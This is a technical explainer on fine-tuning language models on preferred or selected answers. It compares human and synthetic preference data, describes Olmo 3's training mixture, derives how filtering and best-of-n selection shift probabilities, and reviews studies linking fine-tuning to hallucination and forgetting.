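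People influenced the targets at this stage by writing the principles and providing many of the prompts, but no person chose between answers. The targets were the revisions, not the first drafts or the criticisms. Every prompt could contribute a revision, including prompts that a threshold would have excluded. The method is limited by the model's ability to notice and fix its own mistakes, so a harmful detail that the model misses can remain in the target.

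The helpful model that wrote the answers had already been trained with RLHF, so human comparisons indirectly shaped those answers. This stage comes after the reward model for helpfulness and before the one for harmlessness.

### What selection costs

In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) compared answers chosen by humans with answers chosen by models, at equal cost. They fine-tuned three pretrained models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on the preferred answers from sets of comparisons, then ran DPO on the same comparisons. Rafailov and colleagues recommend this procedure when the original SFT model is unavailable.

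The researchers estimated that each human comparison would cost $1.30, based on what another project had paid its crowdworkers. For the synthetic comparisons, an 8-billion-parameter model wrote the conversations and two candidate answers, and a 32-billion-parameter model chose between the answers by taking the majority of 32 votes. Each synthetic comparison cost about one cent for general helpfulness and two cents for summaries. Nearly all of this was spent on judging, which cost about $1,053 in total for the helpfulness data, compared with about $16 for writing it.

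Most of the human work in these datasets was judging answers, so the $1.30 is not the price of a demonstration. Writing a good answer would probably cost more.

Synthetic data did better than human data at every budget up to $1,000, the most the researchers spent on synthetic data alone. For helpfulness, the human comparisons came from HelpSteer3, which trained annotators judged under explicit guidelines. A budget of $100 to $1,000 bought only 76 to 769 of these comparisons, and models trained on them barely improved. With 10,000 comparisons, which cost $13,000, HelpSteer3 beat the best synthetic result for two of the three models. On summaries, human data never matched synthetic data.

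Training on a small amount of human data could make a model's summaries worse. Before any fine-tuning, Qwen-2.5-7B's summaries beat the reference summaries 41% of the time. This win rate fell to 20% after training on 230 human comparisons, returned to its starting level at about 6,000, and reached 52% at 10,000. The researchers suggest that a small training set can damage an existing ability before there is enough data to improve on it.

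With synthetic data, most of the improvement came within the first few hundred dollars of spending, and one model's results on helpfulness fell at $1,000. Banerjee and colleagues suggest that extra examples add little because one small model generated all the answers and another chose the best ones.

Human selection also failed badly with one dataset, SHP, which infers preferences from Reddit scores and counts a comment as better if it outscored an earlier comment on the same post. Training on SHP left all three models worse than they were without fine-tuning. A comment may score well because it is funny or because many people happened to see it, and a forum comment is also an odd example for an assistant to imitate. The experiment doesn't separate these two causes, but restricting the topics and filtering by score did not solve the problem.

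The win rates reflect fine-tuning and DPO together, so they don't isolate the effect of the choice of fine-tuning answers. They also depend on a language model's judgements of the final answers. On 50 helpfulness comparisons, the judging model agreed with two of the researchers 72% and 76% of the time, close to the 80% agreement between the researchers themselves. But it may favour some of the same kinds of answers as the model that selected the synthetic answers, which would bias the win rates towards the synthetic data.

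### What open pipelines train on now

The Allen Institute for AI published its Olmo 3 models along with their training data. A table in *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) lists, by type, the nearly 2.27 million examples for the supervised fine-tuning of the 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, Olmo 3 Think.

| Type of prompt | Examples | Main writer of the answers | How the developers checked the answers |
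|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics and science | 956,835 | QwQ-32B | Replaced unfinished answers, and dropped those that remained unfinished |
| Programming | 669,354 | QwQ-32B | Ran many of the programs on test cases |
| Following exact instructions | 358,915 | QwQ-32B | Ran a program that checked each constraint |
| Languages and tables | 103,578 | DeepSeek R1 | General filters only |
| Chat | 89,854 | DeepSeek R1 | Removed or reduced irrelevant topics |
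| Safety | 89,642 | DeepSeek R1 | General filters only |
| Questions about Olmo's identity | 290 | Not specified | General filters only |

Models wrote nearly all of these answers. Some of the prompts came from OpenAssistant, a collection of conversations written by volunteers, but the developers discarded the volunteers' replies and generated new ones with DeepSeek R1. They wanted the model to reason at length before answering, and the originals contained no such reasoning.

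The checks on correctness were uneven. Programs tested much of the code and the instruction-following answers, but the largest single source, with 752,997 mathematics answers, was checked for completeness. This source has up to 16 answers to each question, so it covers roughly 47,000 questions. The developers kept multiple answers to a question rather than choosing the best one.

The developers filtered out answers that had unclear or non-commercial licences or were too repetitive. To reduce traces of the models that had written the answers, they also removed mentions of other AI companies and answers that contained too many Chinese characters or reflected Chinese political values. A model trained to imitate another model's answers can pick up such features along with the reasoning, including any that the developers did not think to filter out.

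Olmo 3 Instruct, the version that answers without lengthy reasoning, used about 2.15 million examples. Its developers don't report what share humans wrote, but their list of sources puts it at roughly 9% at most. That estimate counts 197,100 examples from three sources. *Multi-SFT* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, classes two of them, OpenAssistant and the academic task collection FLAN, as fully human-written. It describes the third, a multilingual collection called Aya, as partly automatic. Models wrote most of the remaining examples, and the developers replaced old answers from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with new ones from GPT-4.1. For about 200,000 examples of tool use, OpenAI's models wrote the user's request, the tool's output and the assistant's messages.

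The developers used benchmarks to help choose which sources to include. They fine-tuned a model on 100,000 basic examples, then added up to 100,000 from one source at a time and measured the change. Adding a source of examples with exact instructions raised the score on IFEval, which tests how well a model follows such instructions, from 35.7 to 70.4, but lowered a programming score from 35.4 to 25.0. Nearly every source improved at least one benchmark score, so the developers included some of each in the final mixture. This method favours abilities that the benchmarks measure, just as selecting answers by Reddit score favours whatever Reddit users like.

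Further fine-tuning Olmo 3 Think on answers from Qwen3 32B, a strong reasoning model, lowered its performance. The developers then trained it with DPO on comparisons, using Qwen3 32B's answers as the preferred ones and answers from the much weaker Qwen3 0.6B as the rejected ones. The 32-billion-parameter Olmo model improved from 66.2 to 70.7 on the AIME 2025 mathematics competition and from 75.8 to 81.9 on a programming benchmark, though its IFEval score fell from 83.9 to 80.6. A model's answers can therefore be useless as fine-tuning targets but still help in comparisons, which also contain information about what makes an answer worse.

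The developers assumed that the larger model's answer was better in these comparisons, so no person had to choose between the two. Programs and a language model scored the answers during reinforcement learning, so Ettinger and colleagues did not later train a reward model on human comparisons either. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026), which applies part of the recipe to a different model architecture, keeps the Instruct data for fine-tuning and DPO unchanged but adds examples of function calls to the reasoning data.

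Developers who train on other models' answers also have to consider who owns those answers and what the licences permit. *Rufus-Air* records which models wrote the answers in many of its public sources, including DeepSeek-R1, QwQ-32B and GPT-OSS-120B. One of its sources allows research use only. *Multi-SFT* notes that several open projects, including Tülu 3 and Apertus, contain data that proprietary models generated or processed, which makes the data less suitable for developers who need to avoid such material.

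Even a clear rule about who writes the model's answers can be difficult to follow. *Agaram 2.5B* (2026) describes a Tamil language model whose developers allowed leading commercial models to write the user's side of training conversations but not the assistant's replies. An audit of one checkpoint found two lapses. Claude had helped rewrite 37 lines in a set of conversations about the model's identity, including some of the assistant's answers, and two public datasets used in an earlier training stage contained text from commercial models. The developers left the rewritten conversations out of the released model's training data.

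## What does fine-tuning on preferred answers do to the model's probabilities?

Fine-tuning on answers that people approved makes a model write such answers more often. The size of the change depends on how selective people were and how often the model already wrote each answer. One can calculate the change exactly in an idealised case where the model writes the candidates, people keep some of them, and training fits the kept answers perfectly. Real training only approximates that fit, but the calculation shows how much one round of selection can change the model's probabilities.

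### The distribution that training aims for

Let $\pi_0(y \mid x)$ be the probability that the generator writes answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and let $a(x,y)$ be the chance that people keep that answer. Among the kept answers, $y$ has the share

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_0(y \mid x)\,a(x,y)}{\bar a(x)}, \qquad \bar a(x) = \sum_{y'} \pi_0(y' \mid x)\,a(x,y')$$

Each answer's new probability is its old probability times its chance of approval, divided by the overall approval rate $\bar a(x)$ so that the total is 1. With unlimited samples, the SFT loss on the kept answers is lowest when the model $\pi$ matches $\pi^*$, because the average loss splits into two parts:

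$$-\sum_y \pi^*(y \mid x)\log \pi(y \mid x) = H(\pi^*) + D_{\text{KL}}(\pi^*\,\|\,\pi)$$

The entropy $H(\pi^*)$ measures how varied the kept answers are and does not depend on the model being trained. The KL divergence is zero only when the two distributions are equal.

Suppose that a generator gives just three answers to the serendipity prompt:

| Answer | Probability before | Chance that people keep it | Product | Probability after |
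|---|---|---|---|---|
| A good sentence | 0.20 | 0.9 | 0.18 | 0.50 |
| A clumsy sentence | 0.50 | 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.42 |
| Another definition | 0.30 | 0.1 | 0.03 | 0.08 |

The products add up to 0.36, so people approve 36% of the original model's answers. They would approve 58% of the fine-tuned model's. The clumsy sentence stays common after fine-tuning, even though people reject it 70% of the time, because the original model wrote it so often.

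Fine-tuning changes the approval rate from $\bar a$ to $\bar a + \text{Var}(a)/\bar a$, where $a$ is the chance that people approve a given answer and $\bar a$ is its average over the original model's answers. If people approved every answer equally often, the variance would be zero and fine-tuning would change nothing. An answer that the original model never writes keeps a probability of zero, however much people would have liked it.

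Sampling from the fine-tuned model and filtering again multiplies each answer's weight by $a$ a second time. The probabilities become 0.77, 0.21 and 0.01, and the approval rate reaches 76%. After $k$ rounds, each answer's weight is $\pi_0 a^k$, so the model moves towards always writing the good sentence.

Selection favours easy prompts even when every prompt has some approved answers. If a developer samples the same number of answers to each prompt, one with a 60% approval rate contributes six times as many training targets as one with 10%. *Optimizing Chain-of-Thought Reasoners via Gradient Variance Minimization in Rejection Sampling and RL* (2025) describes this effect in mathematical training. Because a network shares its weights across prompts, the easy ones have more influence on what it learns. The imbalance would have no effect on a model that could fit every prompt perfectly.

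### When people pick a winner

People may instead see two answers and keep the better one. Let $w(y)$ be the chance that $y$ beats another random answer from the same model, with a repeat of $y$ counting as half a win. Either position in the pair can hold the winner, so

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = 2\,w(y)\,\pi_0(y \mid x)$$

An answer $y$ gains probability if $w(y)$, the fraction of its comparisons that it wins, is more than one half. Since $w(y)$ cannot exceed 1, training on the winners of pairs can at most double an answer's probability in one round.

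Suppose labelers in the example always prefer the good sentence to the clumsy one and the clumsy one to the definition. Fine-tuning then raises the good sentence's probability from 0.20 to 0.36 and the clumsy sentence's from 0.50 to 0.55, and lowers the definition's from 0.30 to 0.09. The clumsy sentence becomes more common because it is often paired with a definition or with itself. People would approve 50% of the new model's answers, compared with 58% for the approval filter.

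With more candidates, the developer can keep the best of $n$ answers. Patel (2025), in *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE*, describes the usual procedure: sample a group of answers, rank them, and fine-tune on the top one as ordinary SFT data. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, derive the exact distribution of the winner when no two answers have the same score:

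$$\pi^{(n)}(y \mid x) = F(y)^n - F^-(y)^n$$

Here $F(y)$ is the chance that a random answer scores no higher than $y$, and $F^-(y)$ is the chance that it scores strictly lower. The difference between them is $\pi_0(y \mid x)$. An answer can be selected only if it appears among the $n$ candidates, which has probability at most $n\,\pi_0(y \mid x)$, so best-of-$n$ selection can multiply an answer's probability by at most $n$. An approval filter can multiply it by at most $1/\bar a(x)$, so a filter that keeps 5% of the answers to a prompt can raise an answer's probability up to 20 times.

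A common formula gives the total change as a KL divergence:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi^{(n)}\,\|\,\pi_0) \approx \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

Each answer has a rank $u$ between 0 and 1, equal to the share of the model's answers that score below it. If no single answer has much probability, a random answer's rank is spread evenly over this range, while the rank of the best of $n$ answers has density $n u^{n-1}$. The KL divergence is the average of $\log(n u^{n-1})$ under that density. Since $\log u$ averages $-1/n$, the divergence is $\log n - (n-1)/n$.

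| Candidates, $n$ | Largest factor for one answer | $\log n - (n-1)/n$ | Highest possible win rate against the original model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 0.19 | 67% |
| 4 | 4 | 0.64 | 80% |
| 16 | 16 | 1.84 | 94% |

The win rates come from another limit in Beirami and colleagues' paper, $n/(n+1)$. Even the best of 16 is a modest change by the standard of InstructGPT's KL penalty. At $\beta = 0.02$, that penalty would subtract less than 0.04 points of reward for a divergence of 1.84.

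Beirami and colleagues show that the KL formula, which many papers had treated as exact, is only an upper bound. If each answer has probability at most $\delta$, the formula overstates the divergence by no more than $2n(n-1)\delta$, so it is accurate when $n^2\delta$ is far below 1. Replies of several sentences usually meet this condition because the model rarely writes the same reply twice.

The formula can overstate the divergence for short answers. If a model says "yes" and "no" equally often and "yes" is better, choosing from more candidates makes "yes" closer to certain. The divergence therefore never exceeds $\log 2$, about 0.69, even though the formula gives 1.84 at $n = 16$ and keeps growing. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) extends the bound to a family of related divergences. At one end of that family, the divergence depends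 only on the largest proportional increase in any answer's probability, and the bound becomes $\log n$, which corresponds to the $n$-fold limit on that increase.

### How selection relates to reinforcement learning

The same calculation connects filtering to the KL-penalised objective of RLHF. The equation that Rafailov and colleagues use for DPO, solved for the best policy $\pi_r$, gives

$$\pi_r(y \mid x) \;\propto\; e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

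Dividing these products by their total gives probabilities, so this is the filtering formula with $\exp(r/\beta)$ in place of the chance of approval. Suppose a developer samples answers from the reference model and keeps each one with probability $\exp((r - r_{\max})/\beta)$, where $r_{\max}$ is the highest reward of any answer to the prompt. A model that fit the kept answers perfectly would then be the optimal RLHF policy, without any reinforcement learning.

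At a small $\beta$, this filter would discard almost every answer. With $\beta = 0.02$, the chance of keeping an answer is 0.7% if it scores 0.1 below the best and about $2 \times 10^{-22}$ if it scores a full point below. Filtering by ordinary approval optimises much less strongly. One round gives the same result as reinforcement learning with reward $\log a(x,y)$ and $\beta = 1$, and $k$ rounds are equivalent to using $\beta = 1/k$.

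Best-of-$n$ selection is a rougher substitute because it depends only on how the answers rank, not on how far apart their rewards are. In *SuperHF*, Mukobi, Chatain and colleagues (2023) repeatedly fine-tuned a model on its highest-scoring samples and described them as a heuristic approximation of the optimal policy. They added a penalty for moving away from the original model because repeated selection alone can concentrate probability on a few answers.

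The first training step is also closely related to reinforcement learning. A policy-gradient method changes the weights in the direction that raises the expected reward. For a reward $R$ of 1 for a kept answer and 0 for any other, that direction is

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[R\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big]$$

SFT on the kept answers averages the same gradient over those answers only. If the current model has just written all the candidates, this average is

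$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{kept}}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big] = \frac{1}{\bar a(x)}\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[R\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big]$$

The SFT and policy gradient steps point in the same direction and differ only in length. Suppose the model in the example has one adjustable score, or logit, for each answer. The policy gradient is then 0.108 for the good sentence, −0.030 for the clumsy one and −0.078 for the definition. The SFT gradient is 0.300, −0.083 and −0.217, which is 1/0.36, or about 2.78, times as large in each case. The directions match across prompts only if the developer gives every accepted answer equal weight. Keeping one answer per prompt gives hard prompts more weight than the policy gradient does.

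### Where the equivalence ends

After the first step, the fixed training set no longer reflects what the model would write. SFT keeps moving the probabilities towards 0.50, 0.42 and 0.08 and stops there. A policy-gradient method collects new answers from the model and continues until the model always writes the good sentence, unless a KL penalty prevents this.

Qin and Springenberg (2025), in *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning*, describe this difference as a bound. They first rewrite the expected reward as an average over the original model's answers, then use the inequality $z \ge 1 + \log z$:

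$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_0}\left[\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}\,R\right] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_0}\big[R \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big] + \text{constant}$$

When each reward is either 0 or 1, only the kept answers contribute to the right-hand side, which is the SFT objective apart from constants. SFT on selected answers therefore maximises a lower bound on the reward.

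The bound is exact at the start and becomes looser as the model moves away from $\pi_0$. In the serendipity example, the approval rate and the bound both begin at 0.36. At the SFT solution, the approval rate is 0.58 but the bound is only 0.46. The best policy, which always writes the good sentence, has an approval rate of 0.90. Its bound is minus infinity because it gives zero probability to other answers in the kept set, so maximising the bound rules it out.

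To tighten the bound, Qin and Springenberg multiply each kept answer's loss by $q(y)/\pi_0(y)$, where $q$ is a recent copy of the model in training. They test this on a choice between two levers, one that pays out half the time and one that always does. The training data comes from someone pulling both levers equally often. A model trained with ordinary SFT on the successful pulls chooses the better lever two-thirds of the time, while one trained with the weighted loss learns to choose it every time. But the weights can become extreme on long answers, so the researchers limit their range.

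They also fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 1,000 selected reasoning examples. With the weights, it scored 66.7% on AIME 2024, compared with 56.7% for a model trained by ordinary SFT, a difference of three problems out of 30. On the larger MATH500 benchmark, the scores were almost equal, at 94.8% and 94.4%. Another model had written the examples, and the researchers had to estimate that model's probabilities from their own starting model. The theory is sound, but these results are limited evidence that the correction helps much in practice.

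Drawing new samples regularly reduces this problem but does not remove it. Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, trained models on their own correct answers to mathematics problems, making more than one update per batch of samples. To correct for the model's changes between updates, they weighted each token by the ratio of its current probability to its earlier one, and clipped extreme ratios. The average accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model was 52.3% without this correction and 56.1% with it, but weighting without clipping gave lower accuracy than no correction.

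The equivalence also depends on who wrote the answers. When the model writes them, likely answers appear often and unlikely ones rarely, but a demonstration enters the training set regardless of how likely the model was to write it. Rewriting the SFT gradient as a policy gradient then implies a reward of $1/\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ for writing exactly that demonstration. The reward is 2 if the model would write it half the time and 1,000 if it would write it once in a thousand attempts.

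*On the Generalization of SFT* calls the reward implied by standard SFT problematic, and its method multiplies each token's loss by the token's probability. This outperformed SFT on several mathematics and programming tests, but Zhu, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning*, report that the method is unstable on other tasks. Reducing the influence of unlikely tokens also makes it harder to teach the model something new, which is often the reason for using demonstrations.

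SFT and KL-penalised reinforcement learning also differ when the network cannot match the target exactly. SFT minimises $D_{\text{KL}}(\pi^*\,\|\,\pi)$, which becomes large if the model gives almost no probability to an answer that people kept. As Mukobi and colleagues explain, KL-penalised reinforcement learning minimises the divergence in the opposite direction, $D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$, which becomes large if the model writes answers that are rare in the target. An imperfect SFT model therefore tends to spread its probability over everything people kept, while an imperfect reinforcement learning policy may concentrate on only some of the good answers.

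### What the rejected answers would have added

Suppose that the generator in the serendipity example writes 100 answers. People approve 18 of the 20 copies of the good sentence, 15 of the 50 copies of the clumsy one and 3 copies of the definition. If the developer keeps only the approved answers, the two sentences look almost equally good. Without the rejected answers, the developer can't tell whether an answer is common in the training set because people liked it or because the model wrote it often. The weights in Qin and Springenberg's method partly recover this information, but only if the developer knows how likely the original model was to write each answer.

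In the idealised calculation, the definition still becomes less likely, because the three probabilities must add up to 1. A real model can write a vast number of other texts, so the chosen and rejected answers can both become more likely while those other texts become less likely. In *ORPO*, Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024) fine-tuned OPT-350M, a small pretrained model, on only the chosen answers from HH-RLHF, a public set of compared dialogue replies. The log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected answers rose together, and some rejected answers ended up more likely than the chosen ones.

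Hong and colleagues explain that the SFT loss contains no penalty for rejected answers. Raising the probability of one token lowers the others at the same position, but a rejected answer soon diverges from the chosen one, and its tokens then no longer compete with the target tokens. Much of what the model learns from a chosen answer, such as the style of a helpful conversation, also makes the rejected answer more likely. OPT-350M had not been trained for dialogue, so it probably had much of this style to learn.

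The effect also occurs in models that can already answer questions. In *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024) sampled 30 solutions per problem from Llama-2-70B-chat for a set of school mathematics problems. Fine-tuning on the correct solutions raised the probability of the incorrect ones almost as much. This may be partly because correct and incorrect solutions to the same problem often share many steps. The sampling method may also have contributed, because it favoured text to which the model already assigned high probability. Training on such samples can make typical solutions, correct or incorrect, more likely and unusual ones less likely.

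When Pang and colleagues added a DPO term to the SFT loss, correct solutions became more likely and incorrect ones less likely. Accuracy on new problems was 73.1% after one round, compared with 65.2% for SFT on the correct solutions and 55.6% before training. DPO without the SFT term reached only 61.8% and made both correct and incorrect solutions less likely. DPO directly lowers the probability of the rejected answer, but its loss depends on the gap between the two answers, so it can improve while both become less likely. The SFT term prevents this by raising the probability of the correct answer.

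Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Getting More Juice Out of the SFT Data*, also fine-tuned a model on only the chosen replies from Anthropic's data. On comparisons it had not seen, the model gave the rejected replies a higher probability than the chosen ones. This result is less clear because every extra token lowers an answer's total probability, so the chosen replies may have had a lower probability only because they were longer on average. Two other methods, which learned a reward by contrasting the chosen replies with the model's own answers, favoured the chosen replies on the same test. A developer can therefore create a negative signal without collecting rejected answers, although some of the model's own answers may be as good as the targets.

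The change in a response's probability also depends on when in training it is measured. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), a study of how individual training examples affect a model's other predictions, finds that this probability can change direction during SFT, and that it does so at different points for different types of response. A rejected answer that becomes more likely early in training might therefore become less likely later.

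Hong and colleagues add the missing penalty to SFT itself. Their loss is

$$L_{\text{ORPO}} = L_{\text{SFT}} - \lambda \log \sigma\!\left(\log \frac{\text{odds}(y_w \mid x)}{\text{odds}(y_l \mid x)}\right), \qquad \text{odds}(y \mid x) = \frac{P(y \mid x)}{1 - P(y \mid x)}$$

Here $P$ is the answer's probability adjusted for length, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the second term, which falls as the chosen answer's odds rise relative to the rejected answer's. The researchers used a $\lambda$ between 0.1 and 0.25 for their larger models, so imitation of the chosen answers still dominates the training.

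Training that keeps lowering the probability of rejected answers may damage the model, because their log-probabilities can fall without limit, whereas those of chosen answers cannot rise above zero. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) points out that removing rejected answers from the training data avoids this failure but keeps the model closer to the one that generated the answers. The developer must then collect new answers sooner to make further progress.

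Xiong and colleagues found a similar trade-off. Training only on correct answers improved their models quickly at first but rapidly reduced output diversity, and a method that used incorrect answers eventually did better. However, including problems for which every sampled answer was wrong could significantly harm performance. They suggest that judging a solution only by its final result may be too coarse, because training then lowers the probability of the correct steps in a wrong solution along with the mistakes.

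## How does the stage differ from ordinary supervised fine-tuning?

An intermediate stage and ordinary SFT usually minimise the same cross-entropy loss on target answers, but they differ in how the developer intends to use the fine-tuned model. Either kind of training can use human demonstrations, the model's own samples or another model's output, although discussions of SFT often conflate the source of the answers with the purpose of the training. The source can change what the model learns even when all the answers are correct.

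### What the developer should optimise

In ordinary supervised fine-tuning, the fine-tuned model is the product, so its answers should be as good as possible when training ends. The model from an intermediate stage may never reach users, and its value depends on the comparisons, reward model and policy that come after it.

| Use of the fine-tuned model | What to optimise | How to measure it |
|---|---|---|
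| Release to users (ordinary SFT) | The quality of its typical answer | Ratings of the fine-tuned model |
| Writing answers for comparison | How much the comparisons teach a reward model | Accuracy of that reward model on a later policy's answers |
| Starting a reward model | How well the network learns to tell better answers from worse | Accuracy on new comparisons |
| Starting a policy | The quality that reinforcement learning can reach from there | Ratings of the policy after reinforcement learning |

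The last three measurements take more work, because the developer has to carry out the next step before judging the previous one. They can also contradict the first, as when DeepSeek-R1's mathematics scores fell after the cold start and then mostly recovered.

*RLHF Deciphered* describes SFT as a behaviourist approach and RLHF as a cognition-driven one. When SFT is used to improve summaries, the model learns to imitate good examples without a definition of what makes them good. RLHF is an attempt to infer that standard from people's judgements and then train the model to meet it. This approach assumes that a numerical score can represent what people want and that a network can learn the score. Preferred-answer fine-tuning falls between the two, since people's standards determine which answers stay in the data but the model still only imitates those answers.

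### Can correct answers teach a model to make things up?

John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, argued in a 2023 talk that fine-tuning on correct answers can teach a model to make things up. In his example, reported by The Decoder, a model is trained to answer "Sci-Fi" when asked for the genre of Star Wars. If it learned this in pretraining, it gains no new fact but learns to state information it already has. Now suppose it is also trained to answer *Solo* when asked for the name of the spin-off film about Han Solo, but that answer never appeared in the pretraining text. The answer is correct, but the model has no information to base it on, so training may teach it to supply a name whenever someone asks for one.

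Labelers can't easily avoid such questions because they don't know what the model knows. Training on another model's answers has the same problem. Goldberg's essay *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2023) restates Schulman's argument and adds that the imitating model may learn to decline questions it could have answered, because the other model declined them.

Goldberg limits the argument to questions that a model must answer from memory, because a summary can take its facts from the prompt and a story need not be true. The model might memorise only the one answer about Han Solo, which would do little harm. But developers normally want a model to generalise from its examples, and here that would teach it to guess. In reinforcement learning, by contrast, the model's own guesses are usually wrong and earn low scores, so training discourages guessing.

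Goldberg's argument does not apply to tasks such as summarising, where the answer should use only information from the prompt. Ouyang and colleagues used tasks of this kind when they found that InstructGPT's SFT models made things up less often than either GPT-3 or the models trained with RLHF. A commenter on the essay raised this result as an objection.

### An experiment with known and unknown facts

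Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested the argument on Google's pretrained model PaLM 2-S. To estimate which facts the model could already recall, they wrote 10 prompts for each question, each with different worked examples, and collected 17 answers to each prompt. If none of the 170 answers was correct, they classed the fact as unknown. They then fine-tuned the model on equally sized sets of questions with different shares of unknown facts, and tested it on other questions.

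The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. It did best on new questions after 5 to 10 passes over the data, when it had learned most of the known examples but few of the unknown ones. At that point, removing the unknown examples from the training set made almost no difference. After 50 passes, the model had learned every example, and the unknown ones had clearly harmed it. The researchers summarised the relationship with a regression:

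$$\text{accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3\,\frac{N_{\text{known}}}{N} - 8.3\,\frac{N_{\text{unknown}}}{N}$$

Here accuracy is a percentage, $N$ is the size of the training set, and the other two counts are the numbers of known and unknown examples the model has learned so far. If half of the set is unknown, learning that half lowers accuracy by about 4 percentage points. The effect also appeared on types of question absent from training. For example, learning unfamiliar locations could make the model worse at naming the founders of organisations.

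The model also got worse on facts it had known well. After 50 passes over a set of only unknown facts, it correctly answered 55.8% of the questions that it had reliably answered correctly before fine-tuning, compared with 95.6% at the best checkpoint from the same run. This failure is somewhat different from the one Schulman describes, which concerns questions the model can't answer. A model could fail in both ways either because it had learned to guess without using its knowledge or because it was losing that knowledge. Long training alone does not explain the result, because accuracy hardly fell when the researchers trained the model for just as long on known facts.

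Replacing the unknown answers with "I don't know" largely prevented the decline. When half of the training set was unknown, the ordinary model answered 43% of test questions correctly and 57% incorrectly at its best checkpoint. The new labels lowered the correct answers to about 36% of all questions, but also lowered the wrong answers to 22%, and the model declined the rest. Its accuracy on the questions it answered was still 61.8% after 50 passes.

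A model trained on facts that the original model sometimes got right averaged 43.6% on the full test, compared with 40.5% for one trained only on facts that the original model reliably got right. Lambert, in his course slides, credits pretraining with building a model's knowledge of the world, and the slow learning of new facts fits that view. But the choice of fine-tuning examples affected how well the model used the knowledge it already had.

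Gekhman and colleagues studied one model and short factual answers, and they used lower accuracy as a proxy for invention. In an experiment they cite, Sheng-Chieh Lin and others tested the source of the answers more directly. They fine-tuned a model on answers from a pretrained model, and separately on answers from a version that could retrieve documents. The answers based on retrieval made the fine-tuned model less factual, possibly because they contained facts it didn't know.

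*Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) summarises further tests. Kang and colleagues found that a fine-tuned model responds to unfamiliar questions much as it was trained to respond to unfamiliar examples, which helps explain why "I don't know" labels work. Sun and colleagues found that newly learned names become more likely even in unrelated contexts. Most of the earlier studies used short questions without supporting documents and mixed different kinds of knowledge in training. The evidence for the danger is therefore fairly consistent, but less informative about an assistant's long answers.

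### Giving labelers an honest answer to choose

The aim of the stage affects how a developer should deal with invented facts. Goldberg points out that reinforcement learning can't encourage "I don't know" if the model never writes it, so he suggests first using SFT to make the model say it in some cases. Schulman similarly proposed using SFT to teach a model how to express uncertainty and reinforcement learning to teach it when to express it.

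Suppose a labeler ranks four responses to a question the model can't reliably answer. If the model declines once in a thousand attempts, 0.4% of such sets will contain a refusal. If it declines 10% of the time, 34% will. A model that declined 10% of all questions at random would irritate users, but as a generator of responses for ranking, it would give labelers an honest alternative to prefer when the other responses are false.

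Labelers still have to recognise the false answers. According to The Decoder, Schulman warned that they may lack the information to check a claim and that RLHF relies on what sounds convincing. He also said that a reward model trained on rankings barely indicates how much better one answer is than another. This matters because the policy should guess only when the likely benefit outweighs the penalty for an error. If a correct answer earns 1 point, a refusal 0 and a wrong answer −2, guessing scores better than refusing on average only when the chance of being right is above two-thirds.

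### Do answers close to the model's own cause less forgetting?

SFT can also damage abilities unrelated to the new data. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, chemistry questions or tool use, with either SFT or reinforcement learning. They then tested it on six unrelated benchmarks, including tests of general knowledge and programming. When both methods performed equally well on the new task, reinforcement learning left the old abilities nearly unchanged, while SFT reduced them substantially.

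Reinforcement learning trains the model on its own current answers and pushes it away from wrong ones, and either feature could explain the difference. To separate their effects, the researchers compared four methods on the chemistry task. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning, which trained only on the model's correct answers and drew fresh samples at every step, behaved much like full reinforcement learning. Another method, which used fixed correct answers together with wrong answers from an outside model, behaved like SFT. The benefit therefore seems to come from the model's own answers rather than from the negative examples, contrary to an explanation that Lai and colleagues had proposed that year.

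A short calculation shows why a model's own answers are a gentle form of training. Let $\pi_0$ be the original model, $\bar a$ its share of correct answers, and $\pi^*$ the distribution that remains after discarding the wrong ones. For any model $q$ that gives only correct answers,

$$D_{\text{KL}}(q\,\|\,\pi_0) = D_{\text{KL}}(q\,\|\,\pi^*) + \log\frac{1}{\bar a}$$

The first term on the right is never negative and is zero when $q = \pi^*$. Filtering the model's own answers therefore gives the closest model to the original that is always correct. In the serendipity example, 70% of the answers were sentences, good or clumsy. Keeping only those answers and training the model to match their distribution perfectly would move it by $\log(1/0.7)$, or 0.36. Training it to always write one labeler's sentence, which it might have written once in a thousand attempts, would move it by 6.9.

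In Shenfeld and colleagues' experiments, how far the model moved on the new task predicted how much it forgot. They measured this distance with $D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_0\,\|\,\pi)$, the KL divergence in the opposite direction to the one used in the calculation above. It accounted for 71% of the variation in forgetting among the language models and 96% in a small image-classification experiment, where the other direction accounted for 93%. Measures of how much the weights had changed accounted for 58% at most.

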